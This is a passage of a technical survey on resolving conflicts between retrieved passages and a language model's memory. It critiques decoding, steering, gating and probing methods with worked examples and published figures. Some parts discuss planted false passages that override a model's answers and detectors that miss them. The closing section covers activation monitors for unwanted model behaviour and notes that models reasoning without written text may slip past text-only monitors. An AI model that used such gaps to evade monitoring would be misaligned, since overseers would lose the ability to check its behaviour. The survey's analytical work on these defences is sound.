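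The loss on true passages may arise because the method favors the words whose logits the passage raises most, even when it raises them for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose the passage reads "Paris, which lies north of Lyon, is the capital of France". Mentioning Lyon raises its logit from 0 to 4, while the logit for "Paris", the correct answer, rises from 4 to 5 and is still higher. With α = 0.5, however, "Lyon" gets 1.5 × 4 = 6 and "Paris" gets 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 5.5, so the wrong answer now ranks first.

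Context-aware decoding adds little computation when the passages are long. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) counts the tokens the model has to process. The second run repeats the question and the answer so far, but not the passages. With 2,000 tokens of passages, a 20-token question and 10 tokens of answer, the second run raises the total from 2,030 tokens to 2,060.

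Researchers are still revising the method. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent "neutral regression", according to its subtitle, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes a factorized version.

### Mixing scores only where a conflict appears

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, restrict the adjustment to tokens where the passage seems to contradict the model's memory. Their method, CK-PLUG, detects these tokens by entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

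H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. The detector subtracts the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it:

confidence gain = H(without passage) − H(with passage)

In the first Lyon example, the model is nearly certain of "Paris" without the passage (0.13 bits) and torn between the two with it (0.96 bits). The confidence gain is −0.83. A negative value signals a conflict, and CK-PLUG then replaces the token's score with a mixture:

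new score = w × log p(without) + (1 − w) × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

The first term is the model's memory and the second is the passage's contribution. In the example, "Lyon" leads by 3.5 at w = 0, and "Paris" leads by 4 at w = 1. So unlike context-aware decoding as Shi and colleagues used it, the method can push an answer toward the model's memory or toward the passage.

On Natural Questions with altered passages, the memorization ratio of Llama 3 8B was 43.5 percent in ordinary generation, 9.9 percent at w = 0, 42.1 percent at w = 0.5 and 71.9 percent at w = 1. The formula guarantees a result close to ordinary generation at w = 0.5, because the terms for memory cancel and leave half of log p(with), which ranks the tokens in the same order. Bi and colleagues instead take the 42.1 percent as a sign that the method balances the two sources.

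Restricting the change to suspected conflicts helps. Without CK-PLUG, 83.7 percent of Llama 3 8B's outputs contained either the true answer or the passage's answer. At w = 0, the share was 82.4 percent with the detector and 53.8 percent when the researchers applied the mixture to every token.

The detector measures lost confidence, not disagreement. If a persuasive passage gives "Lyon" a logit of 9 and "Paris" 2, the entropy falls to about 0.01 bits and the confidence gain is positive. The detector therefore flags no conflict, even though the passage has completely overridden the model's memory. An operator worried about planted texts would most want a warning in that case. The harmless sentence about Paris lying north of Lyon triggers the detector because it makes the model less certain.

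The published rule also contains an error. An appendix gives a stricter test for the experiments, which requires the confidence gain to be below ε × H(with passage), with ε set to −1 for Llama 3 8B. Substituting the definition of confidence gain reduces this to H(without passage) < 0, which is impossible because entropy is never negative. The test is also impossible to meet with the values for the other three models, which are −1, −2 and −3. Since CK-PLUG changed many answers, the experiments must have used some other rule.

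CK-PLUG can also set w automatically, as H(with) divided by H(with) + H(without), which gives more weight to the more certain prediction. In the Lyon example, w is 0.88 and the model keeps "Paris". Bi and colleagues tested this version with genuine retrieved passages on six tasks and four models. It beat ordinary retrieval in 20 of 24 comparisons, mostly by small margins. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 46.7 percent on HotpotQA and from 45.2 to 46.5 percent on Natural Questions, but fell from 86.4 to 86.1 percent on a fact-checking task. Each score is based on 1,000 questions, so a one-point gain could be due to chance. These results are still more useful than the range of memorization ratios, because a higher score here means more correct answers.

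### Choosing a layer by angle

Lou and colleagues made the broadest attempt to carry a steering vector from simple conflicts to retrieval. Their vector is the difference between a model's average activations without and with a false passage. Most researchers choose the steering layer by trying many and keeping the one that scores best. Lou and colleagues instead calculated the cosine of the angle between the two averages in each layer and steered where it was lowest. They excluded the final layer, where a difference may reflect only the word the model is about to output. If the averages are (3, 4) and (4, 3) in one layer, the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If they are (5, 0) and (3, 4) in another, it is 15/25, or 0.6, so the second layer would be chosen. With this method, Lou and colleagues steered at layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B.

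The angle shows where a passage changes the activations most, but steering there may not be the best way to control the answer. To check, the researchers also steered at each of the other layers, and the layers with wide angles generally gave the strongest effects. Choosing a layer by its angle is therefore a reasonable shortcut that takes little compute.

Their choice of where in the layer to add the vector has less support. They added it after the MLP and state that this gives stronger control than adding it before. In their figures, adding it after the MLP did better in four of eight comparisons, worse in three, and the same in one. For Mistral steered toward the passage, adding it before the MLP gave 71.1 percent and adding it after gave 60.2.

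### The comparison on NQ-Swap and MacNoise

Lou and colleagues compared their vector with eight other methods on four models. The table shows some of their NQ-Swap results as the percentage of outputs that contained the desired answer but not the other one. JUICE adjusts attention heads, and CSKS uses small proxy models to shift a larger one.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, toward memory | Llama 3.1 8B, toward passage | Gemma 2 9B, toward memory | Gemma 2 9B, toward passage |
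|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.7 | 49.4 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
| CSKS | 52.4 | 57.2 | 66.3 | 62.9 |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5 | 53.4 | 74.7 | 64.3 |
| JUICE | 53.4 | 54.5 | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| SpARE | 58.7 | 52.7 | 77.3 | 68.3 |
| Lou and colleagues | 56.8 | 55.5 | 80.9 | 65.4 |

The vector always improved on no steering, while a control vector from a random split of the prompts left the rates almost unchanged. Across the two test sets, four models and two directions, another method did better in at least seven of 16 comparisons. In one of these, the paper bolds its own score for Llama steered toward the passage, 55.5 percent, as the best in its column, although CSKS scored 57.2 percent. Still, a single vector at one layer roughly matched methods that need far more preparation, such as SpARE, which edits hundreds of SAE features.

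The paper also gives the wrong sources for three of the methods it compares against. It credits CK-PLUG to Zhao and colleagues, who created SpARE, and swaps the sources for PH3 and JUICE. These errors do not affect the scores, but anyone trying to reproduce the comparison would start from the wrong papers.

A more serious gap is that Lou and colleagues did not test the two simplest alternatives, a written instruction and plain context-aware decoding. Each of their question-answering prompts contained only the passage, the question and the word "Answer", so the unsteered scores come from a model that was not told which source to use. Adding a sentence such as "Answer only from the passage" might have produced much of the gain.

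The scoring penalises good answers that point out a conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge. Llama first answered 23 when asked how many episodes the fourth season of *The Flash* had. With a moderate push toward the passage, it replied that the correct answer should be 23, not 360. With a stronger push, it answered 360, the passage's false figure. The second reply counts as a success for neither source because it contains both answers. In a sample of 100 outputs from ParaConflict, 34 did.

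Steering failed on some questions at every strength tested. Given a false passage that placed the George V Coast in Africa instead of Antarctica, Llama answered "Africa" without steering and at every strength up to α = 3.0. On a question about when the military last drafted people, steering toward memory produced the Vietnam War, "which ended in 1975", instead of the expected answer, 1973.

Steering toward memory kept much of its effect as the contextual evidence against memory grew stronger. At the strongest of four evidence levels, the share of questions Llama answered from memory fell to 17.1 percent without steering, and steering raised it to 47.9 percent. Steering toward the passage added only 1.3 percentage points at that level, since the model already followed the passage 73.5 percent of the time.

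### Does the vector represent conflict?

When Lou and colleagues steered toward memory, vectors made with irrelevant or supporting passages had much of the same effect as their own vector, which might therefore represent only the presence of a passage. The vectors' effects differed more when steering toward the prompt. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of Llama's answers that came from the prompt.

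| Test | Vector from false passages | Vector from supporting passages | Vector from irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | +14.8 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| MacNoise | +17.1 | +3.8 | +6.6 |
| MemoTrap | +27.3 | +20.2 | +17.8 |
| CounterFact | +3.3 | −3.2 | −5.7 |

On three of the four tests, the control vectors did little or made results worse, so the vector from false passages contains something they lack. Any of the three vectors can make a model answer from memory by removing all trace of the passage. But a vector that represents only the presence of a passage does little to make a model prefer a passage it would otherwise reject, because the model already has one. MemoTrap is the exception, perhaps because it contains an instruction rather than a passage.

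### From false passages to retrieval tasks

Lou and colleagues then applied the vector learned on NQ-Swap to harder tasks without refitting it. RGB and CRAG test retrieval. LoCoMo-Plus tests whether a reply takes account of something the user said earlier in a long conversation. The table gives scores out of 100 without and with steering.

| Model | RGB | CRAG | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 → 82.0 | 23.7 → 25.8 | 32.7 → 36.7 |
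| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 → 79.0 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 28.2 → 45.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0 → 88.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 9.2 → 17.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0 → 86.0 | 27.3 → 28.5 | 32.7 → 35.9 |

Llama's 20-point rise on RGB is the most striking retrieval result, and it means the model became less accurate. The researchers used only the 100 RGB questions with deliberately false passages, and counted the false answer as correct. Steering changed Llama's answer for the winner of the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, for the winner of the 2018 World Cup final from France to Germany, and for the release date of GPT-3 from June 2020 to June 2010, and all three changes counted as improvements. This part of RGB therefore tests whether the model follows the passage, as NQ-Swap does, but with longer documents. Steering did better on this test than CK-PLUG, which reached only 71.0 percent with Llama.

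CRAG is closer to what a user would encounter. Its passages come from web searches and may be outdated, irrelevant or only partly relevant, and answers are scored on correctness. The steering vector improved scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Llama's gain of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. All four models improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the effect is small, and CK-PLUG came within a point of the vector for Llama and Gemma.

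The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from the conversation test, where a user would want the model to follow the prompt. In one example, a user who had mentioned identity theft later wrote about shredding receipts, and only the steered reply connected the two. Qwen's gain of 17.2 points on 401 items is well beyond chance, though no other model gained more than eight points. On LongMemEval, another test of long conversations, CK-PLUG beat the paper's method by 46.8 to 45.4 for Llama and 44.1 to 43.8 for Qwen, but the paper again prints its own scores in bold.

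Parts of the paper contradict one another. It defines a positive coefficient as pushing a model toward memory, but all its examples from the retrieval and conversation tasks use positive coefficients to push toward the prompt. A summary of the gains for Llama lists +2.6 for CRAG and +5.0 for LoCoMo-Plus, but the scores beside them differ by 2.1 and 4.0. The text says that the coefficients for other test sets come from NQ-Swap alone, but a table lists different ones for the same model and direction: 1.6 for MacNoise, 2.8 for MemoTrap and 3.0 for CounterFact.

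That last table also gives the number of valid outputs at each steering strength. On MacNoise, Llama produced 1,047 valid outputs without steering and 749 when steered toward memory, while the success rate rose from 46.7 to 72.4 percent. If the rate covers only valid outputs, steering succeeded on 542 of the original 1,047 questions, or 52 percent, which is a gain of five points rather than 26. On CounterFact, the same calculation gives a loss of about one point rather than a gain of 12. The transfer results for steering toward memory may therefore be much weaker than they look.

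### The cost when nothing conflicts

A fixed vector also changes answers when there is no conflict, and this happened in both directions. The table shows the percentage of Llama's previously correct answers that stayed correct when Lou and colleagues steered it.

| Test | Steered toward memory | Steered toward the passage |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 98.0 | 85.5 |
| MacNoise | 80.8 | 86.7 |
| MemoTrap | 84.2 | 91.1 |
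| CounterFact | 88.8 | 91.7 |

Whether such a cost is acceptable depends on how common conflicts are. On MacNoise, steering toward the passage raised the share of answers from the passage by 17.1 points when there was a conflict and cost 13.3 points when there was none. If x is the share of questions with a conflict, and the passage is right in all of them, the gain equals the cost when

17.1x = 13.3(1 − x)

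which gives x = 0.44. Below that share, the operator would do better to leave the model alone. Another table in the paper puts the gain on MacNoise at only 7.1 points, which would raise the threshold to 65 percent. Few collections of documents contradict a model that often on questions it can already answer.

### AxBench

Research on steering in general gives further reason to compare it with a plain instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested methods for making Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated requests. They used 500 concepts. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

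score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by mentioning the bridge in every sentence while ignoring the request.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
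| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Prompting outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on average, and its lead was larger in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion one. The difference of means was the best method for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it was poor at making the model produce text containing one. A direction that works well for detecting a property may therefore still work poorly for steering.

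*AxBench* may have understated how well SAE features steer, because it took their labels from an automatic system, and a feature with the wrong label will seem to fail. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching their activity to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score on several forums but fell short of prompting. They tested only selected features, keeping at most the 50 best matches from each forum, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than in products.

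Neither study involved conflicting sources. An instruction to mention a bridge is easy to follow, while an instruction to ignore information from training or from the context may be harder. The results for SAE features therefore do not predict how SpARE would compare with a prompt. They do show that a method can easily beat an unsteered model and still do worse than a one-sentence prompt. Lou and colleagues did not include a comparison with such a prompt in their tests.

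### Reliability and lost abilities

A steering vector can work on average but have no effect, or the reverse effect, on some questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect of steering varied greatly between inputs. For some concepts, much of this variation came from spurious biases in the prompts. Vectors often carried over to new prompts, but for several concepts they failed after reasonable changes in wording.

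*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two properties of the training activations that predict whether a vector will work. They are how cleanly the two sets of activations separate, and how closely the difference from each pair of prompts aligns with the average difference, measured by cosine. If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0) and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but each cosine is only 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well. Researchers could check this cosine for a knowledge-conflict vector before steering with it. A low value would suggest that different questions need different steering directions.

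A vector that works reliably may still damage other abilities. Raj tuned settings under a one-point limit on lost accuracy, and such damage was the main reason so few of them held up on new questions. Of 24 such settings, 23 kept their effect on the target behaviour, but only nine stayed within the limit. For the other 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, tuning had already resulted in no steering. Raising the limit from three points to five increased the share of settings that passed both checks by only about four percentage points.

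These effects depended on the vector's direction. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the target behaviours, as in the control by Lou and colleagues.

Raj then measured two abilities that the procedure had not protected. With the settings chosen under the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. That test used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by an average of 6.6 percent, and the loss of fluency correlated at 0.82 with the size of the push relative to the model's normal activations.

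Behaviour in free text also differed from behaviour on the multiple-choice questions used to tune the vectors. Raj had a language model rate written replies from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Flattery changed as intended, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 when steered in either direction, so steering meant to reduce it slightly increased it. In 12 of 288 sets of replies, at least one reply exceeded 4,096 tokens without ending. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1 8B, the model Lou and colleagues used for most of their detailed tests.

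## Steering only when the model's state calls for it

A steering vector with a fixed coefficient pushes every answer the same way, but no fixed preference for one source suits both true and false passages. *TASK Memory* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that keep notes. A note can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to the next, so a constant push toward the notes makes a model follow irrelevant ones.

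Conditional steering applies the push only when a test on the model's activations calls for it. Even a rough test can make steering worthwhile. For the constant push toward the passage that Lou and colleagues gave Llama on MacNoise, the break-even point was 44 percent of questions with a conflict. Suppose a test triggers steering on 90 percent of the conflicts and 10 percent of the other questions, with the same gain of 17.1 points on steered conflicts and the same loss of 13.3 on other steered questions. If x is the share of questions with a conflict, the break-even point is now

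0.9 × 17.1x = 0.1 × 13.3(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.08. As before, this assumes that the passage is right in every conflict.

### Conditional Activation Steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v pushes the model to refuse, and the condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that should trigger the push:

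h' = h + f × αv

f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and θ is a threshold. In some layers the test works better in reverse, with steering applied when the similarity is below θ.

Two prompts from the paper, with invented two-number activations, illustrate the rule. Let c = (1, 0), θ = 0.5, α = 1 and v = (0, 3).

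- "Write a story that glorifies or romanticizes suicide" produces h = (4, 3). The part along c is (4, 0), and the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. This is above the threshold, so the activation becomes (4, 6) and the model refuses.
- "Name two countries that use the Euro as their currency" produces h = (5, 12). The part along c is (5, 0), and the cosine is 5/13 = 0.38. The activation stays at (5, 12), and the model answers.

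In the real experiment, a small Qwen model refused both prompts under ordinary steering and only the first under CAST. Its answer to the second wrongly named the European Union as a country. The gate can withhold steering, but it does not correct the model's own mistakes.

The test measures how closely an activation lies along the line through c, in either direction. For example, (−4, 3) points away from c, but its part along c is (−4, 0), so the cosine between the two is again 0.8.

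To find c, Lee and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in each of 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts, then took the direction along which these averages varied most. They then searched over layers and thresholds for the test that best separated the two groups. The model runs this test once, while processing the prompt. If the prompt passes, the method adds v at every token of the reply.

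The table shows the percentage of prompts that four of the seven models refused, out of 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
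| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |

In these models, the condition gave up between 7 and 15 points of wanted refusals and removed nearly all the unwanted ones.

Gating also helps preserve a model's other abilities. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) steered two Llama models toward attributes such as replying in Arabic and measured their accuracy on knowledge tests. Average accuracy was 70.7 percent without steering. With one attribute, it fell to 62.3 percent under constant steering and 68.1 percent under gated steering. With two attributes at once, it fell to 41.6 percent under constant steering and 63.9 percent under gated steering.

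Harmful and harmless requests differ in subject, which makes them easy to separate. Lee and colleagues also built gates that let a model answer only one category of request, and these worked better for hate speech, which is unlike the other categories, than for legal opinions. A passage that names Lyon as the capital of France has the same subject and almost the same words as one that names Paris, so a condition vector for false passages would have to rely on a much smaller difference.

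### A gate for each dimension

When a prompt passes its test, CAST adds the whole steering vector, including entries for dimensions unrelated to the behaviour. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two further gates that test each dimension of the activation separately.

The separability gate, which they compute in advance, keeps only dimensions that distinguish unwanted text from wanted text. For each dimension, they calculate the AUC for telling the two apart, which is 0.5 if the dimension carries no information. The gate keeps a dimension if

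|AUC − 0.5| > 7 × √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. The square root is the typical chance variation in the AUC of an uninformative dimension. With 700 examples of each kind it is 0.015, so the gate keeps dimensions with an AUC below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The posterior gate runs at every token. It fits one bell curve to a dimension's values in unwanted text and another to its values in wanted text. It allows a push only if the current value is more probable under the unwanted curve. Suppose a dimension averages 4 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with the same spread in both. The curves cross at 2, so the gate allows a push at 3 and blocks it at 1.

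The complete rule is

h' = h + α × g(h) × (s ⊙ r(h)) ⊙ v

Here g is a gate on the whole vector, such as the one in CAST. The separability and posterior gates, s and r, are lists of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If v = (−2, 1, −3), s = (1, 1, 0) and r = (1, 0, 1), only the first dimension passes both gates. With α = 1 and g = 1, the method subtracts 2 from that dimension and leaves the others unchanged.

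Fereidouni and colleagues tested adding GAPS to CAST and to DSAS, which scales the steering by the output of a trained classifier. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

For each method, they tried many steering strengths and reported the lowest toxicity among those that kept perplexity within 5 percent of the unsteered model's and the MMLU score within 3 percent. The posterior gate accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity. With DSAS on Qwen, that gate alone lowered toxicity to 1.86 percent, which was lower than with both gates together.

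GAPS also helped keep models off topics such as babies and churches, but Fereidouni and colleagues did not test it on retrieval. To use it on knowledge conflicts, researchers would need examples labelled with the source the model should have followed.

### SHIFT and SPARK

In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a gate on labels of this kind. They first released the method in June 2026 under the title *SHIFT* and renamed it in a revision that November.

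SPARK has no steering vector. It multiplies the output of every MLP by a number that depends on the current activation. Leaving out a normalisation step, the rule for each layer is

g = 2 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

h' = h + g × MLP(h)

The gate g can take any value between 0 and 2. Training starts with g = 1 everywhere, which leaves the model unchanged. If w · h + b is −1.1, g is about 0.5 and the MLP contributes half as much as usual, while at +1.1, g is about 1.5. Training changes only w and b, about 33,000 numbers for a Llama model with a billion parameters.

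The design assumes that turning down the MLPs makes a model rely more on the passage, although Farahani and Johansson found that copying in Atlas also needed MLPs.

To build the training data, Li and colleagues asked the model each question five times without a passage and kept the questions on which at least three answers agreed. If the usual answer was wrong, they supplied a passage with the right one and trained the model to give it. If it was right, they supplied a related passage without it and trained the model to keep its own answer. For Qwen3-8B, this produced 7,216 examples of the first kind and 7,049 of the second. The model wrote four answers to each question, and reinforcement learning adjusted the gates to favour answers that matched the expected one and had the required format.

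SPARK raised the average F1 score (word overlap with the expected answer) on six standard question sets from 56.0 to 67.0 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 75.1 to 75.9 for Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning reached 65.5 and 75.2. The reported improvement of "up to 3.49%" over competing methods is its lead over fine-tuning on one set with the smaller model. With the larger model, both CK-PLUG and *CoRect* (2026), which looks for the layers that cause a conflict and corrects their activations, scored below ordinary retrieval.

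Li and colleagues also trained reduced versions of the method. The table gives average F1 scores on three of the six sets.

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 59.9 | 78.3 |
| Gates that ignore the activation | 60.2 | 78.3 |
| Gates trained only to produce the right format | 65.2 | 78.4 |
| SPARK | 69.1 | 79.2 |

Gates with one constant value per layer produced almost no improvement, which is good evidence that conditioning on the model's state matters. But in the smaller model, more than half of the improvement came from training on format alone. Shorter answers can raise a word-overlap score even if the model chooses the same source.

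The side effects were small. Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.2 points on MMLU, compared with 5.1 points after fine-tuning of all its weights.

It is unclear from the training data what the gates learned. A passage counted as conflicting if it was on the right subject and lacked the model's answer, even if it stated no false answer. For a question about the French capital, a passage on French history that never mentions the capital would count. The gates could therefore do well by detecting whether the passage contains an answer, without telling a true answer from a false one.

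Results on ConFiQA fit this explanation. In this test, the passage conflicts with the model's memory, and the passage's answer counts as correct. SPARK raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21.3 to 30.3 percent on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and by 1.4 to 2.7 points on the other two kinds of question. SPARK's training was partly meant to teach the model to resist conflicting passages, but these higher scores show that the model followed them more often.

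### Reading the state of the evidence

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to classify the retrieved documents before the model replied. The label was "answer" if the documents supported exactly one answer, "refuse" if they supported none, and "conflict" if two documents gave different answers. The "conflict" label did not cover disagreements between a document and the model's memory.

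The study used 2,391 questions from three standard sets and replaced the names with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory. Each question appeared three times, once for each label, with five documents each time. The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt, in whichever layer worked best. The table compares the probe's accuracy in some of the 16 models with the best result from four prompts with instructions on when to refuse or report a conflict. Guessing would score about 33 percent.

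| Model | Best prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny 90M | 35 | 69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34 | 82 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 80 | 89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | 82 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 67 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50 | 91 |

Huq and colleagues write that the probe beat the prompts in every model, but the two tied in gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model. Several of the others, including Llama 3.2 3B, were base models, which tend to answer regardless of the instructions, so prompting is a weak comparison for them.

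The probe used more than surface cues. A classifier based on the words in the question and documents scored 36 percent, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 33 percent. The most informative layers were usually in the middle of the network, where Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown entities.

The probes' accuracy fell when the prompt changed, for example when the question came before the documents. A probe trained on Llama with five documents scored 84 percent on prompts with five documents and 68 percent with twenty. Huq and colleagues also tested four of the probes on naturally occurring examples from RAGTruth, using only two classes because RAGTruth has no labels for conflicting documents. Accuracy was 84 to 92 percent, but the average F1 score across the two classes, weighted equally, was only 0.63 to 0.65, so much of that accuracy must come from the more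 common class.

### Why a readable state can be hard to control

Huq and colleagues then tried to steer with the same information. They computed difference-of-means vectors from "answer" prompts to "refuse" and "conflict" prompts, and added them at each layer in turn. They tested this on 80 examples, 40 that called for a refusal and 40 for reporting a conflict. They conclude that models are "partly controllable". The gains varied between models and were smaller in the instruction-tuned Qwen and Granite models. Steering in Granite's last layers made its answers worse.

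The test was also too narrow to show useful control. None of the 80 examples was answerable, so the test could not show whether a vector also made a model refuse questions it should have answered. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering had no effect. The probe identified the state of the evidence correctly 82 percent of the time, but the model still answered every question.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, equal to (1, 1) when the documents are sufficient and (−1, −1) when they are not. A probe that reads only the first number classifies every case correctly. Suppose later layers make the model refuse only if the second number is below −4, so the model answers in both cases. Pushing the first number from −1 to −10 raises the probe's confidence that the documents are insufficient, but the second number stays at −1, so the reply doesn't change.

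Adding the difference of means, (−2, −2), changes both numbers. With α = 1, the activation for insufficient documents becomes (−3, −3), and the model still answers. With α = 2, it becomes (−5, −5), and the model refuses. A probe can therefore succeed where steering fails, either because the push is along a direction that later layers don't use or because it is too weak. Huq and colleagues tested only α = 1, so a stronger push might have worked better. If a model never learned to refuse, its later layers might not respond to such a push at any strength.

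Patching gave stronger results than steering. When Huq and colleagues copied the whole activation at the probe's layer from one prompt into another, between 63 and 83 percent of the replies changed substantially. This is causal evidence that the layer affects the reply, but a whole activation carries everything the model has computed at that position, not only the state of the evidence.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found a wider gap when a Qwen model had to recognise hazards. Probes separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model caught only 65 of 144 hazards. Steering with SAE features corrected none of the 79 misses, although 3,695 features were linked to hazards. A stronger steering method corrected 19 of the 79 but made the model miss four of the 65 hazards it had caught.

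A gate that applies steering at the right time cannot make up for a steering vector that lacks the necessary content. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) stored facts about a user, such as a dog's name, as steering vectors. With a gate, about 98 percent of replies to unrelated prompts were identical to the unsteered model's, up from 6 to 10 percent without it. But the models used the stored fact properly at most 15 percent of the time, compared with 96 to 98 percent when the fact was in the prompt. Asked for the dog's name, a steered model typically replied "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

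For retrieval systems, this favours acting on a probe's output in software outside the network. If the probe indicates that the documents are insufficient, the software can search again or withhold the answer, and neither depends on the model responding to steering. RAGLens similarly gives the model written warnings instead of steering it.

### Detecting a conflict does not show which source is right

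Suppose a test could detect every conflict between a passage and the model's memory. A system that follows the passage whenever the test finds a conflict would give the same answers as one that always follows the passage, because the two sources agree when there is no conflict. The test can prevent the side effects of unnecessary steering and let the system warn the user, but it cannot improve the choice of source.

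None of these methods reliably provides the evidence needed to improve that choice. The probe by Huq and colleagues learned to label documents "answer" when they agreed on an invented fact, so five planted texts that agree would probably get the same label. ReDeEP and RAGLens look for statements that the passages do not support, but an accurate repetition of a false passage is supported. SPARK comes closest because its training labels depended on which source was right, but for a new question its gates can use only the model's activations.

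Those activations may reflect how plausible the passage is or how confident the model was in its own answer, but neither reliably indicates whether the passage is true. A false report that one country has a new president and a true report that another country does would both contradict the model's memory, and the activations may look alike. Determining which report is true requires evidence from outside the model, such as the document's date and origin or an independent source.

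### Monitors in use

Developers already use monitors that read activations, although for a different purpose. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and toward work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more.

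Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. They check for unwanted behaviour by the model, not for false passages. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
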